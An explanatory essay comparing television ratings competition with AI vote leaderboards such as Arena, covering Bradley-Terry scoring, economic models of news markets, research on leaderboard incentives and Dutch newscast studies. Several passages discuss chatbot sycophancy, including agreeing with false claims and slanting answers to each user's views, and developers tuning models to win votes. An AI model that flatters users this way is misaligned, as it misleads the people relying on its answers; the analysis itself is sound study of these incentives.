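# Whether Competing for User Votes Favours Style over Substance: Television Ratings and AI Leaderboards

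## How television ratings and AI vote leaderboards work

A vote leaderboard publicly ranks AI models based on users' choices between two anonymous answers. The largest is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. AI companies quote their Arena ranks when they launch new models. Critics see a repeat of television news, where stations competing for ratings allegedly made their programmes livelier and less informative.

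Critics say that votes reward presentation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, argues that people can no longer tell strong models apart by the content of their answers, and so favour long, chatty answers with emojis. The programmer Simon Willison has noted that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. Surge AI, which sells the work of paid human raters and so has a commercial interest in this argument, says the industry is optimising for "hallucination-plus-formatting". Arena's team replies that human preference is worth measuring in its own right. In 2025, when the company was called LMArena, it wrote that preferences are subjective and complex, and that statistical methods can separate the effects of tone and formatting from the rest.

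Style here means the length, formatting, tone, pace and packaging of an answer or broadcast. Substance means its content, above all whether it is accurate, relevant and complete. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising users when they need correction or qualification, falls partly under each. Flattering a user about a poem is mostly a matter of tone, while agreeing with a false claim about a medicine is a factual error.

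Style and substance are hard to separate. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may include facts that a shorter one leaves out, so a voter who prefers either has not necessarily made a mistake. The complaint that voting favours style over substance is convincing when voters prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a plain correct one.

### From viewers to advertising income

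A television rating is the estimated percentage of all television households (or people) watching a programme. In the United States most ratings come from Nielsen, which recruits a panel of homes that resembles the population and attaches meters to their televisions. The meter recognises the programme from an inaudible code in the soundtrack, and household members press a button to show they are watching. Since 2025 Nielsen's national figures have combined this panel with viewing records from set-top boxes and smart televisions in tens of millions of homes. For decades, families in many local markets filled in paper diaries instead. Stations there depended on their ratings during the sweeps, the set weeks of the year when Nielsen measured local audiences and the results were used to set advertising prices.

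A programme's rating affects how much a station can charge for advertising. Suppose a city has one million television homes, and 80,000 of them watch the six o'clock news on one channel, giving the programme a rating of 8. Advertisers buy audiences by the thousand, so at $20 per thousand homes, a thirty-second spot costs $1,600. One more rating point adds 10,000 homes, which cost the station nothing extra to serve, and raises the price of each spot by $200. If the newscast carries sixteen spots a night, five nights a week, that point is worth about $830,000 a year.

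News advertisers mostly want to reach adults aged 25 to 54, so the rating that matters to them may cover only that group. National networks sell much of their advertising time in advance with a promised audience, and owe the advertiser free spots if the programme falls short. Ratings are also rough estimates in small markets. With a random sample of 1,000 homes, a rating of 8 has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so a station can gain or lose a lot of money over a difference due only to chance.

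The meter records which station a television is tuned to. Nielsen averages the audience over the minutes of a programme, so a household that leaves halfway through counts about half as much as one that stays. This gives a station reason to keep viewers as well as attract them. The rating does not measure whether viewers believed the news or whether it was true.

### From a vote to a score

Arena compares AI models in battles. A user types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The user votes for the answer they prefer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. An undecided user can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and then, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws two new models for the next prompt.

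Several rules keep the voting blind. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes don't count towards the official rankings. Answers sometimes reveal which model wrote them, so *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword filter that removes conversations mentioning a model or its maker. In the paper's data up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compared answers to a single question.

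The votes then go into a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Each AI model gets one number, its Bradley-Terry score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with the constant e in place of 10 and without the 400. The version above uses the scale familiar from chess, on which one of their units equals about 174 points. It becomes easier to read as odds, the number of wins per loss:

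```
odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)
```

A gap of 400 points gives 10 to the power 1, or ten wins for every loss, so A wins about 91% of the time. A gap of 30 points gives 10 to the power 0.075, or about 1.19 wins per loss, so A wins about 54% of the time. If the scores are equal, each model is expected to win half the time. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

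A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 540 of 1,000 battles, the odds are 540 to 460 and the best-fitting gap is 28 points. With hundreds of models, the scores have to fit all the pairings together, so A's results against C also affect the estimate of how A would do against B. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Chiang and colleagues favoured the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. To stop the common pairings from dominating, they weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing that pair.

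The site at first used Elo, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. Recent games should count for more in chess because a player's strength changes over a career, but a released model mostly stays the same, so there is little reason for the order of votes to matter. Arena has since extended the formula with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what the ranking would be if the compared answers had the same measured style. The gap between two models' adjusted scores can therefore differ from what the raw votes would imply.

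The gaps at the top are small. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was twelfth with 1,498. By the formula, the twelfth model would still win about 46 of every 100 battles against the leader. A change in presentation that swayed four more voters in a hundred would bring it level with first place, so even a weak preference for style among voters could matter a good deal to a company that wants to be first.

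The formula does not account for a voter's reasons. A vote adds one win to the tally whether the user checked both answers against a textbook or liked the headings in one of them.

### The business of being ranked

Chatbot Arena began as a side project of LMSYS, a research group that had built its own chatbot, Vicuna. After one week, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported 4,700 votes on nine open models, with Vicuna in first place. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The project became a company in April 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September.

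By June 2026 Arena had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Any one ranking is based on far fewer votes. The text leaderboard of November 2026 uses 9.2 million, because Arena also ranks models that make images, video and web pages, and it does not count votes on named models. There are more than eight conversations for every vote, partly because people can chat with a single model without voting, so the ranking reflects the people who take the trouble to vote.

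Angelopoulos put Arena's annualised revenue at $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) pointed out that customers pay for what they use, so this revenue does not renew automatically as subscription income does. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put it at $3.1 billion in October.

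Much of that revenue comes from the companies whose models Arena ranks. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Arena as a business that collects users' preferences and sells them back to the AI laboratories. Nielsen also sells its figures to the broadcasters it measures. Arena and Nielsen therefore both have a reason to keep the companies they measure satisfied, though this doesn't show that either's numbers are wrong.

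A high rank gives an AI company publicity. The Next Web found OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all routinely citing Arena in launch announcements, and Goedecke argues that laboratories depend on excitement that benchmark results largely drive. Votes also reach the companies before launch. Developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena tells users in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers. This feedback is preference data, records of which of two answers people chose, and a company can use it to train a model as well as to rank one. LMArena told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". A firm that sells evaluations has reason to overstate its influence, so this is weak evidence of how large the effect is, but it still counts against the view that the leaderboard only measures models.

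### How far the comparison with television goes

| | Television rating | Arena vote |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Watch, often out of habit | Compare two answers and choose |
| Whether they know the source | Yes, including its reputation | Not until they have voted |
| What they respond to | A whole programme | Usually one answer |
| Whether they can check it | Seldom on the spot, though rivals and critics see the same broadcast | Sometimes, since they chose the question, but few others see the answer |
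| What success brings | Advertising income at a known price | Publicity, customers and guidance for training |

The most important difference is probably that Arena voters do not see the models' names when they vote. This prevents them from voting for a favourite brand, which is a real advantage over television, where a well-liked presenter can keep a weak newscast popular for years. But it also removes reputation, which is one of the main ways an audience can penalise inaccuracy. A viewer who learns that a channel got a story wrong can watch another one next week, but an Arena voter who discovers a day later that the winning answer was false cannot recognise and avoid the same model in the next battle.

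Whether people can check a claim depends more on its subject than on the medium. A television viewer learns by the next day whether the weather forecast was right, but will probably never learn whether a report on a foreign civil war was. On Arena, a programmer can run both pieces of code before voting. But when Goedecke asked the site about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, it returned two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different aims. Goedecke could not say which was better. Seeing two answers side by side helps when they contradict each other, because the reader learns that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't expose a mistake that both contain.

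A television rating counts people who are actually watching, whereas an Arena voter may judge an answer without needing it for anything. LMArena maintains that its votes reflect how people really use AI. Goedecke doubts this, arguing that people who compare answers for the sake of comparing them may be swayed by padding, while people with code to debug will settle on whichever model fixes it fastest. If Goedecke is right, the number of people who return to a chatbot every day would be the closer equivalent of a rating, and findings about Arena voters may not apply to those users.

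### What a case for harm has to show

"Ratings ruined the news" and "votes are ruining AI" each combine three claims, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported all three.

1. Audiences reward style over substance. To test this, a researcher has to vary presentation while holding content fixed, or find people choosing the less accurate of two items. The mere popularity of long answers or crime stories won't do, since people may want the information in them.
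2. Producers respond. Broadcasters and AI companies would have to change what they make because of the score. Meta's entry of a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena is the obvious candidate on the AI side. In television the incentive is easy to price. It is harder to price for an AI company, which earns nothing directly from a vote and also has to satisfy paying customers who use its models for work.
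3. Accuracy falls as a result. This requires some measure of accuracy that does not itself come from the audience, and a reason to think that competition for approval caused the fall, as opposed to, say, a cut in the newsroom budget.

Any of the three can be false while the others are true. Voters might love headings and companies might supply them without making answers any less accurate, since a correct answer stays correct when headings are added. A scoring system could also exert selection pressure, making traits that score well more common, and still favour accuracy on balance if voters usually notice mistakes. Arena overlooks this in its 2025 reply to its critics when it maintains that any sizeable gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". This is true by definition if an improvement is whatever voters prefer, so it doesn't answer the criticism, and it needs evidence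 if an improvement means better substance.

For AI, the third claim also needs a baseline. Models have become much more accurate since 2023, while Arena grew, so critics must mean that models would be even more accurate today if companies had paid less attention to votes, and nobody can observe that directly.

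## Economic models of competition for an audience

Economists can reason about what AI models would be like without votes, or television news without ratings. They make assumptions about what audiences want and can observe, and what producers earn, then work out how everyone would behave. In most of these economic models, competition improves information when people want the truth and can tell who supplied it. It can make information worse when people also want something else, such as agreement or a topic of conversation, or when they miss errors.

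### When rivals expose each other

In *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) distinguish between distortions of the news that come from suppliers and those that come from demand. Supplier distortions arise when an owner pushes a political agenda, a government pressures editors, or a newsroom saves money on reporting. Demand distortions arise when the audience prefers something other than the truth. They argue that competition is good at correcting supplier distortions but does not reliably correct demand distortions.

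One of their supply-side models, simplified from work by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, concerns bribery. Several outlets hold the same damaging story about the government. Publishing it would bring in revenue R, shared among the outlets that publish. The government offers each outlet a bribe to keep quiet. An outlet that breaks ranks would have the story to itself and collect all of R, so each bribe has to be at least R. If silence is worth V to the government and there are N outlets, it can afford to pay each one at most V/N. It can therefore buy silence only if

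```
V / N ≥ R
```

If silence is worth $10 million and the story would earn $3 million, the government can buy off three outlets but not four.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation is closer to the question of accuracy. In it, good news firms always find the story, while weak ones find it only if they pay for reporting. Readers can't see which kind a firm is, but they give more business to one they believe is good. A weak firm with a monopoly has no reason to pay for reporting, because when it prints nothing, readers can't tell whether it missed a story or there was no news. If it faces a good rival, readers can see when it misses a story, so it pays for reporting as long as that is not too expensive. Gentzkow and Shapiro extend the argument to errors. Readers of a lone newspaper seldom find out that it was wrong, but they learn a lot when a competitor convincingly contradicts it.

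A competitor can expose an outlet's errors even if the two serve different customers. The Boston Globe and the Los Angeles Times have few readers in common, but each paper's readers hear about the other's big stories. In 2004 conservative blogs revealed that CBS had based a report about George W. Bush's National Guard service on a forged memo. Other broadcasters repeated the charge and CBS apologised on air, so even people who watched only CBS learned of the mistake. Several CBS staff were dismissed or asked to resign.

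This mechanism works only if the audience values accuracy, hears about errors and remembers who made them. Arena's side-by-side answers help voters notice errors, but voters cannot hold a past error against a model because the voting is blind.

### Audiences that like agreement

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed instead, in a 2005 model that Gentzkow and Shapiro discuss at length, that readers value accuracy but also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Newspapers in the model can slant their coverage to match those beliefs. If readers all lean the same way, every newspaper slants in that direction, and someone who reads all of them still gets a false picture. If readers lean in different directions, newspapers divide the market and slant their coverage differently, so a reader who took several could combine them and work out the truth.

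But most people don't read several papers, so adding competitors can make things worse. With more papers to choose from, a reader can find one closer to their own views and avoid hearing the other side.

Readers may also prefer news that agrees with them because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of someone who is sure that Elvis Presley is dead, sees a tabloid report that he is alive, and reasonably concludes that the tabloid is unreliable. In the same way, a partisan who wants accurate news will rate a like-minded source more highly, so a monopoly outlet has a reason to tell readers what they already believe. Competition helps in this case, because readers who want accuracy feel misled and leave when a rival exposes the slant, while readers who came for agreement stay.

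The two motives produce the same choices until somebody exposes an error, so they are hard to distinguish using audience figures alone. The same problem arises with sycophancy. A voter who picks the answer that agrees with them may want flattery, or may think it is correct. Pointing out an error in the answer would change the vote only in the second case.

Chatbots also weaken the one protection against slant that varied tastes provide in the Mullainathan-Shleifer model. A newspaper has to print one version for all its readers, so a reader can compare it with a paper that has a different slant. A chatbot can give a socialist and a libertarian different answers, each matching the user's views. If every developer's model did this, consulting several of them would not correct the slant, because they would all favour the same user's views.

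A preference for light material is another demand-side problem, and it can arise even if nobody likes falsehood. A voter who follows budget policy spends their own time on it, while most of the benefit of an informed vote goes to other citizens. People therefore watch less political news than would be good for society, and competing outlets supply what they choose. Gentzkow and Shapiro accept this argument but doubt that limiting competition would help much, since many viewers offered only serious news would watch none. They add that competing outlets have good reason to make facts clear, entertaining and memorable, which matters because a dry report that nobody remembers doesn't inform anyone.

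### Lowering quality to avoid a price war

In *Manufactured Ignorance*, Jann and Schottmüller (2025) present a model in which competition makes the news less accurate, even though viewers have no preference for slanted news and accurate reporting costs the broadcasters nothing.

Two broadcasters first choose how precise their reporting will be, and then set their prices. Viewers see both the precision and the price. They want to know the facts, and also what their neighbours believe so that they can talk to them. Some viewers will only consider one of the broadcasters, so neighbourhoods differ in what most people watch.

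Suppose both broadcasters report perfectly. Their products are then almost interchangeable, so viewers choose the cheaper one and profits are low. If one broadcaster, A, adds a little noise to its reports, it loses some viewers because its news is worse. But the people watching A now believe slightly different things from everyone else, and the best way to find out what they believe is to watch A too. Viewers whose neighbours mostly watch A become reluctant to leave it for a slightly cheaper rival. Both broadcasters can charge more, and if viewers care enough about their neighbours' opinions, A gains more from the higher price than it loses from the smaller audience.

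How much is enough depends on the numbers. Jann and Schottmüller write α for the weight viewers give to predicting their neighbours' beliefs, relative to knowing the facts. They write λ for the share of viewers who would never switch and δ for the size of a neighbourhood. When the facts and the noise both follow a bell curve, the two broadcasters cannot both settle on full accuracy if

```
α > 4δ(1 − λ) / 3λ
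```

With λ and δ both at 0.1, as in one of the paper's worked examples, the threshold is 1.2, so neighbours' opinions would have to matter somewhat more to viewers than the facts do. In some outcomes both broadcasters are moderately inaccurate, and in others one is perfectly accurate while the other is poor. A monopolist in this model reports everything accurately, because noise would only make people less willing to pay. Adding a free and fully accurate public broadcaster triples the threshold for the private broadcaster but does not necessarily solve the problem.

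The assumption about conversation is plausible. In a 2010 survey that Jann and Schottmüller cite, 72% of American adults said they followed the news partly because they enjoyed talking about it. The price in the model can also be extra advertising, so the model could apply to free television. However, viewers may not be able to observe accuracy as perfectly as the model requires. Jann and Schottmüller present the model as an explanation of a mechanism, not as a set of testable predictions.

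The mechanism hardly applies to Arena. Voters pay no price, so a developer that made its answers worse would lose votes and get nothing in return. The mechanism could matter more for subscriptions, if people came to value using the same chatbot as their colleagues.

### Developers competing for rank

Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI leaderboards. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring and no voters. The paper assumes that each developer's model has a given underlying quality, that the developer can pay for extra training that raises the model's test score without making it better in general, and that rewards depend on rank.

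They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. The argument runs from the bottom of the table upwards:

- In any equilibrium, better models score at least as well as worse ones. This follows from assuming that extra training never helps a weak model catch up more easily at higher scores.
- The model in last place therefore gains nothing from training for the test, and its developer stops paying for it.
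- The developer one place up can now stop as well without being overtaken, and so on up to the leader.
- The only possible equilibrium is one where nobody trains for the test and the ranking reflects true quality.

This equilibrium holds only if overtaking the next model up always costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. Otherwise there is no equilibrium, and developers keep spending money to overtake each other.

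A model can overtake a rival with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They estimated that 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. If the organisers first gave every model the same 3,000 steps of practice, a developer would need another 384,668 steps to change it. The larger figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the training they ran. The basic reasoning is still sound, since overtaking is harder once every model has practised and made the easy gains.

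On a vote leaderboard, the equivalent of training for the test would be polishing an answer's style. Places near the top of Arena are a few points apart and bring a lot of publicity, and the economic model predicts an endless contest under those conditions. Arena's style control works a little like the shared practice, since it reduces what a developer gains from better formatting than its rivals. The reassuring half of the result applies less well to leaderboards, because it assumes that all developers get the same return from extra training at a given level of quality. A company with a weaker model but an unusual talent for charming voters could therefore stay ahead of a company with a better model.

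### Whether competition makes models alike

Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, ask what happens when developers try to maximise win rate, the share of the time that users choose their model. Users have many kinds of task and usually, but not always, pick the best model for each. Their mistakes follow a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, so they pick the worse of two models more often when the two are close in quality.

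Improving the worse of two models can lower the average value users get, because they pick it more often. Suppose one model gives answers worth 5 and another gives answers worth 1. Users pick the worse model about 2% of the time and get 4.9 on average. If the worse model improves to 4, users pick it 27% of the time and their average falls to 4.7.

Win rate also affects what developers choose to improve. Suppose an existing model scores 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 points of quality to divide between them. A model that scores 6 on both tasks wins 73% of the time. A model with all 12 points in one task wins nearly always on that task and almost never on the other, so it averages 50%. A developer seeking the higher win rate would therefore split the points evenly. Users would prefer the specialist, since they could use it for one task and keep the old model for the other.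 The answers they chose would score about 8.5 on average, compared with 5.7 under the even split. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a strong enough newcomer will always even out its win rate across tasks, although a weak one may do better by specialising. They also show that two rivals making small improvements will both work on the same task.

The size of the users' loss depends on the assumption that quality on a single task can rise without limit. When Donahue and Raghavan capped scores at 10, as on a real benchmark with 13 tasks, the two strategies looked more alike. A model built to maximise win rate scored between 6 and 10 on every task, while the best model for users scored 10 on twelve tasks and skipped the thirteenth. Specialists are also less useful to someone who wants to use only one chatbot.

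The proposed remedy is to multiply a model's win rate by the value of its answers, for instance by asking voters for a score out of ten. This would reward an excellent answer more than one that was barely better than its rival. It would not help with hidden errors, because a voter who misses a mistake when choosing between answers will also miss it when scoring them.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, reach a less gloomy conclusion by letting developers differ in what they are good at. Each developer invests in several skills, such as coding and creative writing, and its payoff is its average win rate minus the cost of the investment. Developers that get similar returns from investing end up with similar models, but they can specialise if each is much more productive in a different skill. In one example with two developers and two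 skills, each developer is four times as productive as the other in a different skill and invests only in that skill.

They then compared this with Arena scores for 422 models from 59 organisations, recorded between March 2024 and September 2026. Overall performance has converged. From July 2024, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were behind. For every 10 points by which a company trailed the best rival in a category, its next flagship gained an extra 4.8 points there. Some of this could be chance, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but their checks found that chance could not explain the whole pattern.

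The models still differed in what they did well. After adjusting for each company's overall strength, Raman and colleagues found that Google's and Meta's models were relatively better at creative writing and long conversations, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at following instructions. Most of these differences were not consistent over time. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter.

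The paper also uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The effective number of developers in use, a count that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold on the service between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic. This suggests that Arena scores are somewhat related to what people choose for their own work, though 150 points is a wide band. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model 150 points behind the leader would lose about 70% of their battles.

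Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and the models would probably have converged to some extent anyway as techniques spread between companies. The study also measures improvement in votes, so the gaps would shrink in the same way whether every developer had learned to check facts or to use headings. In both this model and Donahue and Raghavan's, a better answer means one that users are more likely to choose.

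According to *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), the theorists Ohad Einav and Nir Rosenfeld found that platforms competing for users often put market share ahead of accurate predictions.

### An example with presentation and accuracy

The following toy example is the author's own. A developer has ten units of effort to divide between presentation and accuracy. Each unit of presentation is worth 1 to voters. Each unit of accuracy is worth 3 if the voter notices it, which happens with probability p. The developer wants to maximise its appeal to voters:

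```
appeal = presentation + 3p × accuracy
```

If voters notice accuracy with probability p, a unit of effort spent on accuracy earns 3p on average, while a unit spent on presentation earns 1. Accuracy therefore earns more when p is above one third. When voters notice accuracy 40% of the time, it earns 1.2 per unit and gets all ten units of effort. When they notice it 30% of the time, it earns 0.9, and all ten units go to presentation.

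These voters value accuracy three times as much as presentation. If accuracy benefits them even when they do not notice it, they would get 30 units of value from an accurate model and only 10 from a well-presented one. They end up with the worse model because they cannot reliably tell which is more accurate when they vote.

The sudden switch at one third is an artefact of the simple arithmetic. In practice, the first hour spent on formatting probably achieves more than the hundredth. If accuracy and formatting each improve with the square root of the effort spent on them, so that four times the effort gives twice the result, the developer shifts its effort gradually as p falls. Accuracy gets 69% of the effort when p is one half, 50% when p is one third, and 8% when p is one tenth.

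Later discovery changes the result, provided that it costs the developer something. Let q be the chance that a user eventually finds out about accuracy, or the lack of it, that they missed at first. Let r be the share of the developer's reward that comes from people who know whose model they used and can leave. With the original straight-line returns, a unit of accuracy is then worth

```
3 × [p + r × q × (1 − p)]
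```

The table takes q and r to be one half. Presentation is worth 1 throughout.

| Chance of noticing accuracy at once (p) | Worth of accuracy, votes only | Worth of accuracy with later discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.98 |

The point at which the developer gives up on accuracy falls from one third to one ninth. If r is zero, however, later discovery makes no difference, even if users eventually find every error. This is the case for a developer that cares only about its Arena score, and for training on votes, because people vote before discovering the errors. A company with a valuable reputation could therefore still accidentally train its models to neglect accuracy.

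The example assumes that presentation and accuracy compete for the same effort, which is not always true. Adding headings takes so little effort that a developer can do it without taking anyone off fact-checking. Presentation can also change p. A clear layout may help a voter spot a mistake, while a confident tone may hide one. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in their work on employees with several duties, who tend to neglect the ones their employer can't measure. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite this work when they warn how hard it is to give news producers the right incentives.

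### What remains to be measured

The most important unknown is how often voters notice errors. An average could mislead, because if voters caught most broken code but few invented legal citations, developers would have good reason to improve only the code. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in otherwise similar answers and counting how many fewer votes those answers get.

Researchers also need to know how varied people's tastes are. If nearly everyone likes the same style, all developers will move towards it, as newspapers do when their readers share a bias. If tastes differ, there is room for a plain and careful model alongside a chatty one, but a single ranking that combines all the votes could hide those differences.

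Finally, competition has a different effect if reputation carries over from one use to the next, which depends on how many television viewers and paying chatbot customers leave after discovering an error. The effect also depends on how much AI companies earn from those customers compared with what they gain from ranking high in votes by strangers.

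## Newscasts under more and less competition

Researchers test whether competition for ratings changes the news by watching recorded newscasts and noting what each item was about, who spoke and how the crew filmed it. They then compare years, countries or stations that faced different amounts of competition. The results are clearest for style. Newscasts with more rivals tend to have more personal stories and, in some places, more close-ups or faster cutting. The studies have conflicting results on subject matter, and none of the main ones checked whether the reports were accurate.

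### The race to the bottom

Most of this research tests the claim that competition starts a race to the bottom. The economist James Hamilton argued in *All the News That's Fit to Sell* (2004) that market incentives lie behind many complaints about journalism, including those about soft news. According to *Study* (2018), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Hamilton expected local stations with strong rivals to chase viewers with cheap, sensational pictures of murders, car crashes and storms.

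The argument depends on marginal viewers, people who don't like the news enough to watch it regularly. Suppose 80,000 homes watch a newscast every night, almost regardless of what is in it, and another 20,000 might or might not watch. The regulars would like more coverage of the city council, but adding it wins no new homes and may put off some of the 20,000. The producer therefore adds crime and celebrities, but not so much that the regulars stop watching.

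The political scientist John Zaller discusses Hamilton's argument in *Market Demand for Civic Affairs News*, but his own explanation gives journalists a larger role. In *A Theory of Media Politics*, a book manuscript drafted in 1999 and revised in 2017, he argues that journalists, like university researchers and clergy, would like to offer something more sophisticated than most of their customers want. A monopoly or a subsidy lets them do so, but competition takes that freedom away, and the news becomes less serious despite their objections. Zaller predicts that a newcomer will enter with a lighter programme than its established rival's, and that the rival will then reluctantly follow.

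Zaller also expects the pressure to grow with the size of the market. A newscast costs about the same to make for a small audience as for a large one. Winning another 1% of viewers adds 5,000 people in a market of 500,000, but 180,000 in a market of about 18 million, such as New York's.

Zaller defines high-quality news as "information about matters of general political or social significance". This measures relevance to citizens, which is part of substance, but not accuracy. A report on the federal budget scores well even if its figures are wrong, and a careful account of a murder trial scores badly. Competition is strongest when several programmes offer the same kind of news to the same audience, in the same medium and at the same hour.

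### American news before and after new rivals

Zaller gathered ten comparisons between more and less competitive parts of the news business, and calls some of them "extremely soft". The largest change was in Pennsylvania, where the share of local news about government, education and politics fell from 54% in 1976 to 15% in 1992, while sensational and human-interest stories rose from 25% to 48%. One researcher coded ten local news programmes in 1976, and Slattery and Hakanen applied the same scheme to the same stations in 1992.

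Managers wanted viewers. One told the researcher John McManus that reporters should imagine being given a certain number of viewers at the start of a story, and that the station wanted them back at the end. But Zaller concedes that a manager could want this even without rivals. A monopoly also earns more from a larger audience.

For the national networks, Zaller had an assistant read summaries of three months of evening news in each of three years. Serious coverage of national government and foreign affairs took up 58% of the news in 1969, 59% in 1981 and 36% in 1997. The timing fits the theory, because local news and cable channels grew quickly after 1981. But data from three years can't separate the effect of competition from that of the more profit-minded owners all three networks acquired in the 1980s, or of the end of the Cold War, which probably left them with less foreign news of the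 kind they were used to covering.

The history of the CBS magazine programme *60 Minutes* is better evidence, because it tests two predictions at once. The programme had no direct competitor until about 1980, at least two from then on, and about six after 1990. Zaller's team scored its stories from 1 for private interest, such as an interview with Elizabeth Taylor, to 5 for information useful to citizens. Its stories averaged about 3.8 in the years without competition. The new programmes scored lower, as Zaller predicted, and *60 Minutes* eventually declined too, but most of its decline came after 1994, well over a decade after the first rivals appeared. Either the programme withstood competition for a long time or something else changed in the mid-1990s.

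If competition lowers quality, newspapers should improve when they lose competitors. Zaller looked for this effect in American dailies, where the share with no local competitor rose from about 40% to about 80% in the 1920s. By one count of stories in six big-city papers, reporting became more factual between the 1860s and the 1950s. But much of the improvement came before the rivals disappeared, so Zaller accepts that these figures don't support the theory.

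### Dutch newscasts in 1995 and 2001

The Netherlands offers a more careful before-and-after comparison. The public broadcaster NOS was the only provider of Dutch television news until 1989, when the commercial broadcaster RTL started a newscast. From late 1995 the number of general channels rose from four to nine. In 1999 another commercial company, SBS, launched a newscast and scheduled it just before the other two.

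Hendriks Vettehen, Nuijten and Beentjes (2005), in *News in an Age of Competition*, compared the main evening newscasts from March 1995 with those from March and early April 2001. The sample contained 275 items from 13 days in 1995 and 423 items from 14 days in 2001. Nine graduate students coded the items for 15 signs of sensationalism, which the researchers defined broadly as anything likely to grab attention.

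The coders sorted items by subject using a list of 31 categories. An item had a dramatic subject if it dealt with sex, violence, crime, death, drugs, disasters, riots, fires, famines or terrorism. The coders also noted production techniques: whether the item contained a zoom, a shaky "eyewitness" shot, added music, or a face filling at least a quarter of the screen. They divided the item's length by its number of shots to get the average shot length. They also recorded whether anyone named an emotion, whether the item showed someone's personal situation, and whether politicians, experts or ordinary people spoke.

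Eight of the 15 signs increased. Close-ups rose most, from 7% of items to 25%. Dramatic subjects made up 53% of items in 1995 and 50% in 2001, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dramatic pictures, such as fires and dead bodies, fell from 50% to 42%.

These totals compare two newscasts in 1995 with three in 2001, so part of the increase comes from the new one, SBS. The table separates SBS from the two older programmes. The middle column averages the 2001 results for NOS and RTL, weighted by each programme's number of items.

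| Items containing | NOS and RTL, 1995 | NOS and RTL, 2001 | SBS, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close-up | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| A zoom-in | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Someone's personal situation | 4% | 11% | 24% |
| An ordinary person speaking | 25% | 25% | 46% |
| A politician speaking | 30% | 27% | 23% |
| A dramatic subject | 53% | 48% | 54% |
| Dramatic pictures | 50% | 39% | 48% |

The older programmes adopted close-ups, zooms and personal stories, but they did not give more time to ordinary people. All of the increase in time for ordinary people came from SBS. This fits Zaller's prediction about newcomers, at least for style. SBS covered more dramatic subjects than NOS in 2001, but the difference could be due to chance.

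RTL's average shot shortened from 8.7 seconds to 6.6, while NOS's lengthened from 8.0 to 10.7. Dramatic subjects fell from 56% to 45% of items at NOS and hardly changed at RTL. NOS relied on advertising for only part of its income, which may be why it could use more close-ups without covering more crime.

Some of the smaller increases are uncertain. Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a change in the predicted direction and so are easier to pass. Three of the eight increases (dramatic sounds, named emotions and ordinary people speaking) would fail the usual two-sided test. The coders' agreement about eyewitness shots was also poor once the researchers allowed for chance. But the increases in close-ups, zooms and personal stories are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

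The study provides weaker evidence that competition caused the changes, because it has no comparison country where competition stayed the same. Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues accept that small digital cameras may have encouraged some of the new camera work, though cameras can't easily explain why newsrooms started telling more personal stories. They also suggest that journalists' habits limited coverage of dramatic subjects, which already made up about half the news in 1995.

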